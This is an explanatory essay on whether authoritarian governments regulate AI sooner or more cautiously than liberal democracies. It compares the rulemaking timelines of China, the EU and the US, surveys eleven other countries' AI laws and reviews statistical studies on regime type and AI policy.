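# Do authoritarian governments regulate AI more, and develop it more cautiously, than liberal democracies?

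## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Researchers have not settled whether authoritarian governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) more than liberal democracies do, and develop it more cautiously. The question belongs to AI governance, the study of how states, companies and international bodies control the technology. Most of the debate concerns China and the United States, the two leading competitors in AI. One side argues that a ruling party that does not answer to voters can slow a dangerous technology when elected politicians cannot or will not. The other side wants democracies to develop powerful AI first, and considers Chinese leadership in AI dangerous in itself.

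### The case for authoritarian caution

The shortest version of the case for China has four premises. American companies may build whatever no law yet forbids, so their government acts after the fact, if at all. Chinese companies work where the rule of law is weaker, and their managers know that officials may jail them or close the company. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, the US government will probably not intervene in time. And the Chinese Communist Party does not have to make a profit, so it has less reason than a company to sacrifice safety for revenue.

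The argument depends most on the premise about profit, which has the least support. A government that does not seek profit may still seek growth, military strength or its own survival, and none of these is the same as safety. The threat of jail doesn't ensure safety either, because a manager who fears prison avoids whatever officials punish, which may be a political joke rather than an unsafe training run. People who find the argument attractive often grant that Chinese censorship mainly protects the Party, and they would not trust the Party's own aims.

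A stronger version of the argument does not assume good will. It holds that the more the Chinese Communist Party wants to protect its power, the more readily it will stop an AI that threatens that power. Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, supplied much of this argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih pointed to a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making group. As Shih paraphrases him, Ding wanted China to invest in AI but not to go all out before it knew what the brakes were. Shih attributes this caution to a fear that someone, abroad or inside the Party, will use AI to take power from the Party. He expects officials to place people in agencies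 and companies who can stop a system, and he is almost certain that such people are already at the headquarters of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

Shih inferred that DeepSeek has a team able to shut the system down because China's big internet companies have similar teams; he offered no direct evidence of it. His example of what would prompt a shutdown was a flood of material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, spreading faster than censors could contain it. That is a brake, but he described it as a response to a political danger, which leaves open whether anyone would use it in response to a technical one.

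*The Hopium Wars*, a 2024 essay by the MIT researcher Max Tegmark, quotes an opposing view from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead by scaling quickly and keeping key resources such as chips from its adversaries. In the forum thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025), the commenter Erich Grunewald wrote that voters, courts, a free press and non-profit groups can push American decisions about AI in a responsible direction, and that Chinese secrecy would hide early warnings. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at a human level.) Tegmark doubts that any of this is needed to explain safety rules, because the United States, China and nearly every other country already set safety standards for other products out of self-interest. If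 AI follows the same course, regime type may matter little in the end, although self-interest alone does not explain why one country would act years before another.

### Five claims in one

The statement that authoritarian states handle AI more carefully combines five claims. Any one of them could be true while the other four are false, as comparing an imaginary autocracy with an imaginary democracy shows.

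1. Authoritarian states make AI rules sooner. Suppose the autocracy issues a binding rule four months after the first popular chatbot appears, years ahead of the democracy, but the rule asks only for a company's name and address. Its rulers want the fastest growth they can get, its developers skip tests that the democracy's developers run, and officials rewrite the rule every spring, so that services vanish and return.
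2. Their rules are stricter. The autocracy legislates last, and it copies a demanding foreign law in order to sell its AI abroad. Its rulers have no more reason than elected ones to hold AI back, its developers evade the law, and erratic raids knock services offline.
3. Their rulers have more reason to restrain AI. The autocrat fears that rivals will use AI in a coup, a fear few elected leaders share. But his ministries quarrel, a thin rule arrives years late, companies race on regardless, and each new product sets off a panic.
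4. Their developers take fewer risks. The autocracy's companies sell to banks that refuse unreliable software, so they test at length. The government has written no rules and wants more speed, and by decree it switches hospitals and courts from one AI system to the next.
5. Their deployment is more stable. The public uses a handful of dull state-run AI services that barely change from year to year. No rule requires this. The rulers are paying for a race to the frontier, and behind laboratory walls their developers run experiments that the democracy's companies would refuse.

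Evidence for one of these claims therefore gives little support to the others. The date of a Chinese regulation helps show how quickly China regulates AI, but judging how carefully DeepSeek tests its models requires evidence about DeepSeek itself.

### Which governments count as authoritarian

Regime type means how a country's rulers gain and keep power. It ranges from liberal democracy, where elections are fair and courts and rights limit the government's power, to authoritarian rule, where rulers have no real chance of being voted out. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg scores countries with the help of several thousand scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses that data to sort countries into four classes as of the end of 2025.

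| Class | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive; basic freedoms absent | China, Vietnam |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom of expression and association, and elections not free and fair enough | Singapore, Hungary |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedoms | United States |
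| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law | Germany, Japan |

The United States is an awkward choice for comparing China with a liberal democracy, because it lost that status in 2025 for the first time in more than fifty years. Its score for the legislature's power to check the president fell most sharply, by a third in one year, while its scores for elections held steady. Nord and colleagues also mark the country as a borderline case, because it might still belong in the liberal class given the margin of error. Even so, an American AI policy from 2023 and one from 2026 may come from governments of different types.

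Hungary has since moved the other way. Its label describes the country under Viktor Orbán, whose party governed for sixteen years until voters removed it in April 2026. In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) found the new government using its two-thirds parliamentary majority to dismantle the old system, though he cautions that it is still early, four months in. The EU's AI Act binds Hungary, Poland (an electoral democracy) and Germany alike, so nobody can infer a member state's AI rules from its regime label.

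A government's label as authoritarian or democratic also does not settle how it uses AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, distinguish authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices, which can occur under any regime. They compared six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a Chinese platform that they class with surveillance and policing tools. They found features that enable abuse in both democracies and autocracies, in different mixtures, though they had expected these features to vary significantly by regime type. The features were administrative data brought together under police control, gaps in regulation, and human checks that users ignored in practice. Because they chose systems of surveillance and control, their comparison shows that democracies run some such systems, but not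 how common they are.

### Regulation, caution and pacing

Regulation means binding rules that a state can enforce with penalties, as opposed to guidance or voluntary pledges. Regulatory speed is the time from a stated trigger, such as the release of ChatGPT, to a rule that binds AI developers or providers. Some rules impose pre-launch control, which requires a company to pass an assessment, file documents or get approval before its service reaches the public.

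Caution means accepting delay, cost or lost capability in order to lower a risk from AI. A government that turned away foreign chips to protect its own chip makers would slow its AI laboratories, but this would not be caution because its purpose would not be to lower such a risk. A claim about caution also has to specify the risk, since a government can take great care over subversive speech and none over a model that might help someone build a weapon. Pacing, a more demanding kind of caution, means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability (the capability of the most advanced general-purpose models) so that safeguards can keep up.

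A government's ability to restrict AI is also separate from its willingness to do so. In Shih's account, Xi Jinping has a great deal of ability, because his stated preference settles policy and officials who delay carrying it out risk being purged. But Shih also thinks Xi cares about technology chiefly as a contest with the United States, which gives little reason to expect him to use that power against a model that helps China compete. An American president who did want to stop a training run would need legal authority, and a court might block him.

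Restraints also differ in the stage at which they apply. Development covers the training and testing of a model, and deployment begins when people put it to use. Tegmark observes that most safety law governs sale, as with drugs, but that for work that might start a pandemic, standards also apply in the laboratory. He puts potentially uncontrollable AGI in the same category. The distinction matters because loss of control (AI systems acting outside human direction when people cannot readily stop them) could begin before any public launch, and a rule about what public chatbots may say would not address it.

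Stable deployment means that the public uses AI without sudden harm, disorder or abrupt policy reversals. This can conflict with caution. If Shih's plug-pullers shut down a service that millions of people relied on, they might end a danger, but they would also cause the kind of abrupt disruption that stable deployment excludes.

A state that bans chatbots from criticising its leaders while paying for frontier training regulates AI, because the ban carries penalties. It is also cautious in a narrow sense, since it accepts a less capable chatbot to lower a risk to its rulers. But it shows no caution about loss of control, and funding frontier training is the opposite of pacing. The ban is good evidence that the state can make companies obey, but not that it would make them stop development. China, as Shih describes it, is much like this. Officials use human censors to screen online content,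 and he expects them to invest heavily in AI and help DeepSeek find chips.

If a company pauses training because its own test results alarm its managers, although no law requires a pause, it is showing caution in development, which the state's chatbot ban did not affect. This restraint is the company's rather than the state's, so the company can resume training whenever it chooses, and its rivals need not stop. If the company is American, the pause counts as evidence of caution among developers in a democracy, but it does not make American rules any stricter. Courts and legislators deserve some of the credit if managers acted because they feared lawsuits or a coming statute. Similarly, the state deserves some of the credit when a Chinese company shelves a model because it fears the regulator will intervene.

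### Who makes AI policy

That regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet and data regulator. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, it is also the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules. The CAC is also a Party organ, under the name Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. A national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, issues safety standards and guidance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, also help shape policy. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation to the 2024 AI talks with the United States.

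These offices' work to restrain AI overlaps with their work to promote it. The CAC co-authored MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which set out how large models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) should spread through industries from aerospace to pharmaceuticals. A newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, represents China in international discussions of frontier risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who grew worried in the late 2010s, and judges that international attention made safety a possible policy priority, though one below economic growth.

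The United States has no counterpart to the CAC. Congress passes federal statutes, the president directs federal agencies through executive orders, and the agencies apply older laws within their own fields. Sheehan recalls that the United States sent officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department to the 2024 talks. The Commerce Department also set up the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test advanced models. State legislatures write AI laws too, so looking only at federal rules would miss some binding regulation.

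## How quickly China, the European Union and the United States made their rules

China had a binding rule on chatbots in force less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The European Union (EU) took more than two and a half years, and the US Congress has still not passed such a rule. These dates are the best evidence that authoritarian states regulate AI sooner, but they are weaker evidence than they look because China's lead comes from rules that a single agency can write. China has no comprehensive AI law, which its legislature would have to pass, while the EU has had one since 2024.

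### China

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces China's first binding rule on algorithms to a 2017 backlash against ByteDance, whose news apps used software to choose each reader's headlines. The Communist Party saw this as a threat to its control over what the public discussed. A Party document called for measures on recommendation algorithms in December 2020, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft in August 2021, and the final rule took effect on 1 March 2022. The rule covers many uses of AI, although it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

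The next rule covered "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for text, images, audio and video that software generates or alters. The CAC finished it on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. Its wording already covered most generative AI, but CAC officials decided it was inadequate because they had written it with deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) in mind. A visible label works better on a doctored video than on a chatbot's answers, and the rule did not cover services that run offline. So they drafted another rule for almost the same applications and published it on 11 April 2023.

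That draft would have required providers to ensure that their training data and their chatbots' output were true and accurate, which no developer of large language models could guarantee. The Carnegie Endowment describes the pushback as unprecedented. Scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. In July 2023 the CAC issued a softer version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. In March 2025 regulators added a rule on labelling AI-generated content, which took effect that September. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls, still in draft, on 23 AI technologies, including the trained parameters of the largest models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

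China has moved more slowly on a comprehensive AI law. In June 2023 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a draft that year. Sheehan expected a draft in late 2023 or 2024, then six to eighteen months of revision. Instead the government postponed the law and adjusted its existing rules piece by piece. The Carnegie Endowment links the delay to a weak economy and to the fear, after ChatGPT's release, that Chinese companies had fallen behind.

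On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on AI legislation. China still had no national AI law then, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The NDRC's plans include safety standards for a model's whole life cycle, transition periods for companies and trial schemes for particular industries, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. Three days after the announcement, the legislature's standing committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, among others, and ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no new law on AI.

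### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before China had published a draft of its first rule. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then had to agree on a text, and they were still working on it when ChatGPT appeared. Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, say that ChatGPT surprised European policymakers and led them to add separate duties for general-purpose models.

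Bargaining shaped the Act's rules. The Act places its strictest duties for AI models on those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Chun and colleagues report that this threshold was a compromise between camps that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. France's president lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

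Most of the AI Act's duties took effect later. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from 2 February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine model providers for ignoring their duties until 2 August 2026, when it also gained powers to inspect models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

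By then the EU had postponed the most demanding part of the Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before duties were due to start for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, were delayed by a year to 2 August 2028.

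According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would need and that member states were late in setting up their regulators. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their single point of contact would be, a step due in August 2025 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The amendment also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026.

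### The United States

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023. By Chun and colleagues' count, it set more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies, and nearly all of its requirements applied to government rather than companies. The main exception was an instruction to the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. The White House announced in January 2024 that the government had begun to use this power. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) summarises his replacement order as a call for US leadership in AI and the removal of barriers to its development.

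States have passed binding laws in the meantime. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A milder successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has regulated employers' use of AI to judge video interviews since 2020. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

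Republicans in Washington have tried several times to override these laws. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for a single national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

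Congress has not passed a federal AI framework. In June 2026 two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed one that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). They introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and the bill's Democratic author, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Republican president can also veto any bill the new Congress passes.

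The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary measures. A June 2026 order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order gives officials no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits.

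The federal government has not added any safety duties for developers since then. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies under existing consumer law, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

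### Counting the days

How the three compare on speed depends on which events mark the start and end of the count. The table gives three ways of counting, up to 2 December 2026.

| What the count measures | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ChatGPT's release to duties for providers of such systems | 258 days | 976 days, or 1,341 until the Commission could fine them | 1,128 days (California) |
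| From the first draft rule to the first duty in force | 186 days | 1,383 days | About 690 days (California) |
| From the announcement or proposal of a comprehensive national law to its entry into force | More than 1,250 days, and unfinished | 1,198 days | No such law |

Counting from ChatGPT's release, China made its rules much faster than the European Union or the United States. Its time would be even shorter if the count included the deep synthesis rule, which covered most generative AI and took effect 41 days after the release. The count excludes that rule because the CAC finished it before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot have been a response to ChatGPT. China was partly ready because the Party had worried about deepfakes for years.

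Second place is less clear. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied 152 days before California's law did. But if a binding rule has to carry penalties, California was first, because its law carried fines from the start, 213 days before the EU's duties did. The US federal government has gone more than 1,460 days without a lasting rule. It had a temporary one in the reporting duty under Biden's order, which officials began to use about fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. That was well before the EU's duties applied, but the reporting duty ended with the order.

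The second row counts from each place's first official draft. China's is the August 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms, and the EU's is the Commission's proposal. California's is SB 1047, a bill introduced in February 2024 and later vetoed, because SB 53 grew out of it. China is still first, but the EU drops to last. The EU published its draft 128 days before China did, but took almost four years to turn it into a duty that applied to anyone. Sheehan reports that Chinese policy analysts had hoped to learn from the European debate, but the Act moved so slowly that they had to go ahead without a model to follow.

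A wider definition of an AI rule would put the United States ahead of China. Illinois's law on video interviews took effect 26 months before China's first rule, but the definition of regulatory speed used here excludes it because it binds employers that use AI, not the companies that build it. A Utah law that has required some businesses to disclose their chatbots since May 2024 is excluded for much the same reason.

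China's lead does not appear to extend to comprehensive AI laws. By December 2026, it had spent longer preparing a national AI statute than the EU took to turn a published proposal into a law in force. The two periods are not exactly comparable, because the EU's starts with a complete bill and China's with an announcement that officials would begin writing one. Counting the Commission's own preparation would lengthen the EU's figure.

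### Why one agency moves faster than a legislature

A Chinese agency rule goes through few formal steps. In Sheehan's reconstruction, the CAC first brings a problem to the Party's Central Committee. If the committee approves it as a subject for regulation, the CAC drafts a rule, often with help from scholars at other ministries' think tanks. It publishes the draft for comment, revises it, and persuades other ministries to sign the final text, which gives them a stake in enforcing it. The rule then takes effect without a vote in the legislature. The CAC called its generative AI measures "interim", which signals that it may revise them.

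China's National Data Administration gave the public ten days, from 26 November to 6 December 2026, to comment on its draft guidance on data for AI, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). For binding rules, the CAC took about three months to turn its generative AI draft into a final text, 126 days for recommendation algorithms and 301 days for deep synthesis.

A statute needs several bodies to agree. In the EU, the Commission proposes it, and the Parliament and the Council must agree on it. In the United States, both houses of Congress must pass the same text and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each house overrides a veto. A Chinese statute must pass the legislature, but the legislature does not seem to be what is delaying the AI law. Xinhua's *China's draft law calls for fair, equitable global anti-corruption governance system* (2026) reports that the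 bill on cross-border corruption had its first reading in late August 2026 and its second on 2 November. The bill passed on 6 November, about ten weeks after its first reading. The AI law has more likely stalled earlier, among the ministries that would have to agree on a draft, where Sheehan expected most of the bargaining to happen.

Agencies in democracies can also make rules quickly when they already have the legal power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. It didn't need a new law because Congress had already given it power over exports. The Cyberspace Administration of China likewise wrote its generative AI measures under existing cybersecurity and data laws. No American agency has a comparable general power over chatbots, so Congress would have to pass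 a law before an agency could make a federal rule on them.

China therefore moved quickly partly because its regulator already held broad powers when ChatGPT appeared. Regime type may help explain those powers, since a ruling party that faces no opposition in the legislature, and no court willing to strike down its rules, can give an agency wide authority at little risk to itself. But a democracy could also create such an agency, which might close much of the gap in the first row of the table.

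Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* offers a simpler explanation, that the Chinese government is "free from the burden of compromise" and can settle its internal differences quickly and in secret. Sheehan's research contradicts the claim about compromise. He describes ministries competing to get their own policies adopted higher up. He also found no sign that Xi Jinping had directed the AI rules the way he directed the Zero COVID lockdowns or the halt to the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company. Sheehan thinks Xi sets the general direction of AI policy and acts as a backstop, while people further down fill in the details.

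Many of those details came from outside the CAC. Journalists and academics had documented how delivery apps drove couriers into dangerous working conditions, and the recommendation rule gained protections for workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. Tencent popularised the phrase "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding substitute for "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it. After the 2023 lobbying over generative AI, the NDRC, the planning agency responsible for economic growth, signed the final measures second of seven bodies. The order of signatures is a sign of rank in Chinese government.

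Chinese regulators do compromise, but with fewer parties, none of which can publicly veto a rule. Companies can argue that a requirement is unworkable, but nobody in the debate could have argued that the Party should not control what chatbots say. These limits make agreement easier to reach, and they may explain more of China's speed than secrecy does, since much of the argument over the 2023 draft was public.

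Legislatures can also move quickly when their members agree. The Digital Omnibus was in force about 250 days after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The CAC took longer to finalize its draft deep synthesis rule, but that rule imposed new duties, while the Omnibus mostly gave companies more time to comply.

### How long the rules last

An office that can issue a rule without anyone else's approval can also withdraw it that way. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months before his successor ended it with a signature. Companies that had built reporting systems to comply with it no longer had to use them.

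The CAC has similar freedom but has used it differently. It gave up the harshest demands of its generative AI draft in about three months, before any company had to meet them. It had published that draft only 91 days after the deep synthesis rule took effect, because it already thought the older rule inadequate. Sheehan notes that such revisions confuse companies trying to comply, and that regulators accept this confusion in order to keep up with the technology. But China kept the rules it had brought into force and built on them. For example, the register of algorithms created by the 2022 rule also appears in the two rules that followed. The evidence that China drops AI rules as quickly as it makes them is therefore weak, and it comes from a draft. The 2023 revision does show that the CAC can loosen its demands within a few months when the government's priorities change, without the consent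 of a court or legislature.

Legislatures can also weaken or delay AI statutes. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems by at least a year, but kept the rest of its Act in force, including the duties for general-purpose models. Both changes required a vote by a legislature, whereas Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day in office.

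The obstacles that make a law slow to pass also make it harder to override. American states are still regulating AI "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). There is no federal AI law partly because it is hard to get a majority in Congress. For the same reason, Congress has not overridden California's law after a year and a half of attempts.

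## Whether the type of government predicts AI regulation across countries

China, the European Union and the United States differ in wealth, legal tradition and the strength of their AI companies as well as in type of government, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Looking at eleven more countries helps a little. Among those eleven, authoritarian states are somewhat more likely than democracies to have a binding law that covers AI across the economy. But the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and it reverses under a looser definition of such a law.

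### Eleven more countries

Two of the five authoritarian states have a general AI law. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted one on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026 (Aw, Pham and O'Leary, 2026, *Vietnam’s AI law now in force*). Kazakhstan's took effect in January 2026. *AI legislation*, a survey of 178 countries by the commercial website Comparitech, describes the Kazakh law as close to the EU AI Act in its principles but less detailed. The law bans social scoring and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and requires labels on AI-generated video, audio and images.

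Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates do not appear to have a general AI law, although the evidence on them is thinner. Comparitech counts six countries outside the EU with comprehensive AI legislation. Five are China, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam, so at most one of these three states could be the sixth. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia among the six jurisdictions that have introduced the most AI laws, but that list also includes Britain and the United States, which have no general law. The Emirates are better known for promoting AI. The state founded a university devoted to AI, and the Emirati company G42 signed a $100 million deal in 2023 to build a supercomputer for training models (Zhang, 2024).

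Among the six democracies, only South Korea has a general AI law with penalties for companies. Its parliament passed the law in December 2024, a year before Vietnam passed its own, and the South Korean law took effect in January 2026. The science ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. It can also fine companies up to about $20,000, whereas fines under the EU's AI Act can exceed $40 million.

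Japan passed an AI Promotion Act in 2025 that works through guidance, requests for information and public disclosure. Prabhakar and colleagues note that it has no penalties for the private sector. Taiwan's legislature passed an AI Basic Act in December 2025 that sets out principles and leaves detailed rules to government agencies.

Britain relies on its existing regulators. Its official policy, a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", contains no binding requirements, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a classification of AI rules. The Canadian government's proposed AI and Data Act had failed by July 2025, according to CNTI, a research centre on news and technology. Brazil's Senate approved a general AI bill in December 2024, but the lower house had not voted on it when Comparitech published its survey in early 2026.

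The table classifies countries only as authoritarian states or democracies. The scores come from Comparitech and are out of 14. For comparison, EU countries score 12 or 13 and the United States scores 4.

| Country | Regime | General AI law | Date | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Authoritarian | Yes | In force March 2026 | Score 10; notice to a ministry before some launches |
| Kazakhstan | Authoritarian | Yes | In force January 2026 | Score 11; bans on some uses, labels |
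| Russia | Authoritarian | None known | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Authoritarian | None known | – | – |
| Saudi Arabia | Authoritarian | None known | – | – |
| South Korea | Democracy | Yes | In force January 2026 | Score 10; small fines, power to suspend services |
| Japan | Democracy | Yes, without penalties for companies | Passed 2025 | Guidance and public disclosure |
| Taiwan | Democracy | Yes, mainly principles | Passed December 2025 | Details left to agencies |
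| Brazil | Democracy | Bill pending in early 2026 | Senate vote December 2024 | Would ban some uses and assess high-risk ones |
| Canada | Democracy | Bill failed | By July 2025 | – |
| United Kingdom | Democracy | No | – | Existing regulators and guidance |

Comparitech's score is a weak measure of strictness, because it mostly counts the topics a law covers. South Korea's small fines earn the same credit as the EU's large ones. Kazakhstan gains a point for requiring AI systems to be energy-efficient, though the survey found no details of what that involves. Kazakhstan's one-point lead over South Korea is therefore poor evidence that companies there face tougher rules.

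### Counting the countries

If a general AI law counts only when companies face penalties for breaking it, the eleven countries divide like this:

| | Binding general AI law | No such law |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | 2 | 3 |
| Democracy | 1 | 5 |

Two of the five authoritarian states have such a law, compared with one of the six democracies. This is very weak evidence that authoritarian states regulate more. If three laws were assigned at random to these eleven countries, at least two would land in authoritarian states 42 percent of the time.

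The result also depends on individual countries. If Brazil's bill became law, two of the six democracies would be in the left-hand column, and the gap would nearly close. Counting Japan and Taiwan, whose general laws lack penalties for companies, would instead put three of the six there and move the democracies ahead.

Including the three main cases makes the count even less stable. China and the United States change it little, because neither has a general AI law. The EU can change it a great deal, depending on whether it counts as one government or 27. If it counts as one, two of eight democracies have a binding law, compared with two of six authoritarian states. If each member counts separately, the figures are 27 of 33 democracies and three of seven authoritarian states, including Hungary, which was still an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025. But the members share one Act that they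 negotiated together, so they did not make 27 separate choices.

Even this small count shows that authoritarian rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding AI law. South Korea, a democracy, has one, while at least two of Russia, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have none, according to Comparitech. But the sample is too small to show how much regime type matters, and it isn't random, so a different selection could change the balance. El Salvador, another electoral autocracy, has a national AI law, and including it would raise the authoritarian count to three in six. However, one Salvadoran legislator complained that only one of the law's provisions deals with the ethical use of AI.

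### The statistical studies

None of the larger studies measures how cautiously countries develop AI. The best-known one, a 2022 article by the political scientist Filgueiras, compared 30 developing countries and found that the authoritarian ones did better at developing AI. Filgueiras combined data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development with the Bertelsmann Stiftung's ratings of political systems. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how far each country belongs to categories such as "authoritarian" and identifies combinations of conditions that go with a given result.

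That finding does not support a claim of restraint and may even count against it. A government can develop AI quickly by putting few obstacles in its companies' way. According to the literature review in *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* (McIlvaney, 2025), Filgueiras also observed that countries with weaker democracy tended to design AI policies with fewer regulatory barriers.

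McIlvaney's own study comes closer to the question. It is an undergraduate thesis at McMaster University in Canada, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed paper, but its design is clear. He took 2,010 AI policies from the OECD's records, which 69 countries adopted from 2016 to 2023, and sorted them into the OECD's four categories, including 372 under "Guidance and Regulation". He then tested whether a country's score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy predicted how many policies of each kind it adopted in a year. He controlled for income per person, government effectiveness, the quality of the government's digital services, and the general growth of AI policy over time.

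McIlvaney found that democracy did not predict the number of policies in any category. For guidance and regulation the p-value was 0.5, meaning that a link at least as strong as the one he found would turn up about half the time even if democracy had no effect. The expected number of policies in this category did fall from about 1.5 at the bottom of the democracy scale to about 0.7 at the top, but the margin of error was wide. McIlvaney calls the results inconclusive, and they are compatible with a real effect in either direction.

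The thesis's measure of regulation is also imprecise. The OECD category mixes binding laws with voluntary standards, advisory bodies and policies to attract skilled workers. A set of principles and a law with heavy fines each count as one policy. McIlvaney had to exclude the EU's own policies because the EU has no democracy score. His data also end before any of the general laws in the table above.

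Peer-reviewed work from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to test whether regime type predicts AI regulation. Hilliard and colleagues, writing in *Royal Society Open Science*, compare the content and enforcement of AI laws in eight jurisdictions, including China, Russia, South Korea and Singapore, but do not test the role of regime type statistically. *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper by Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) covering 47 countries, links democracy to lower public acceptance of AI, which is a measure of attitudes rather than regulation.

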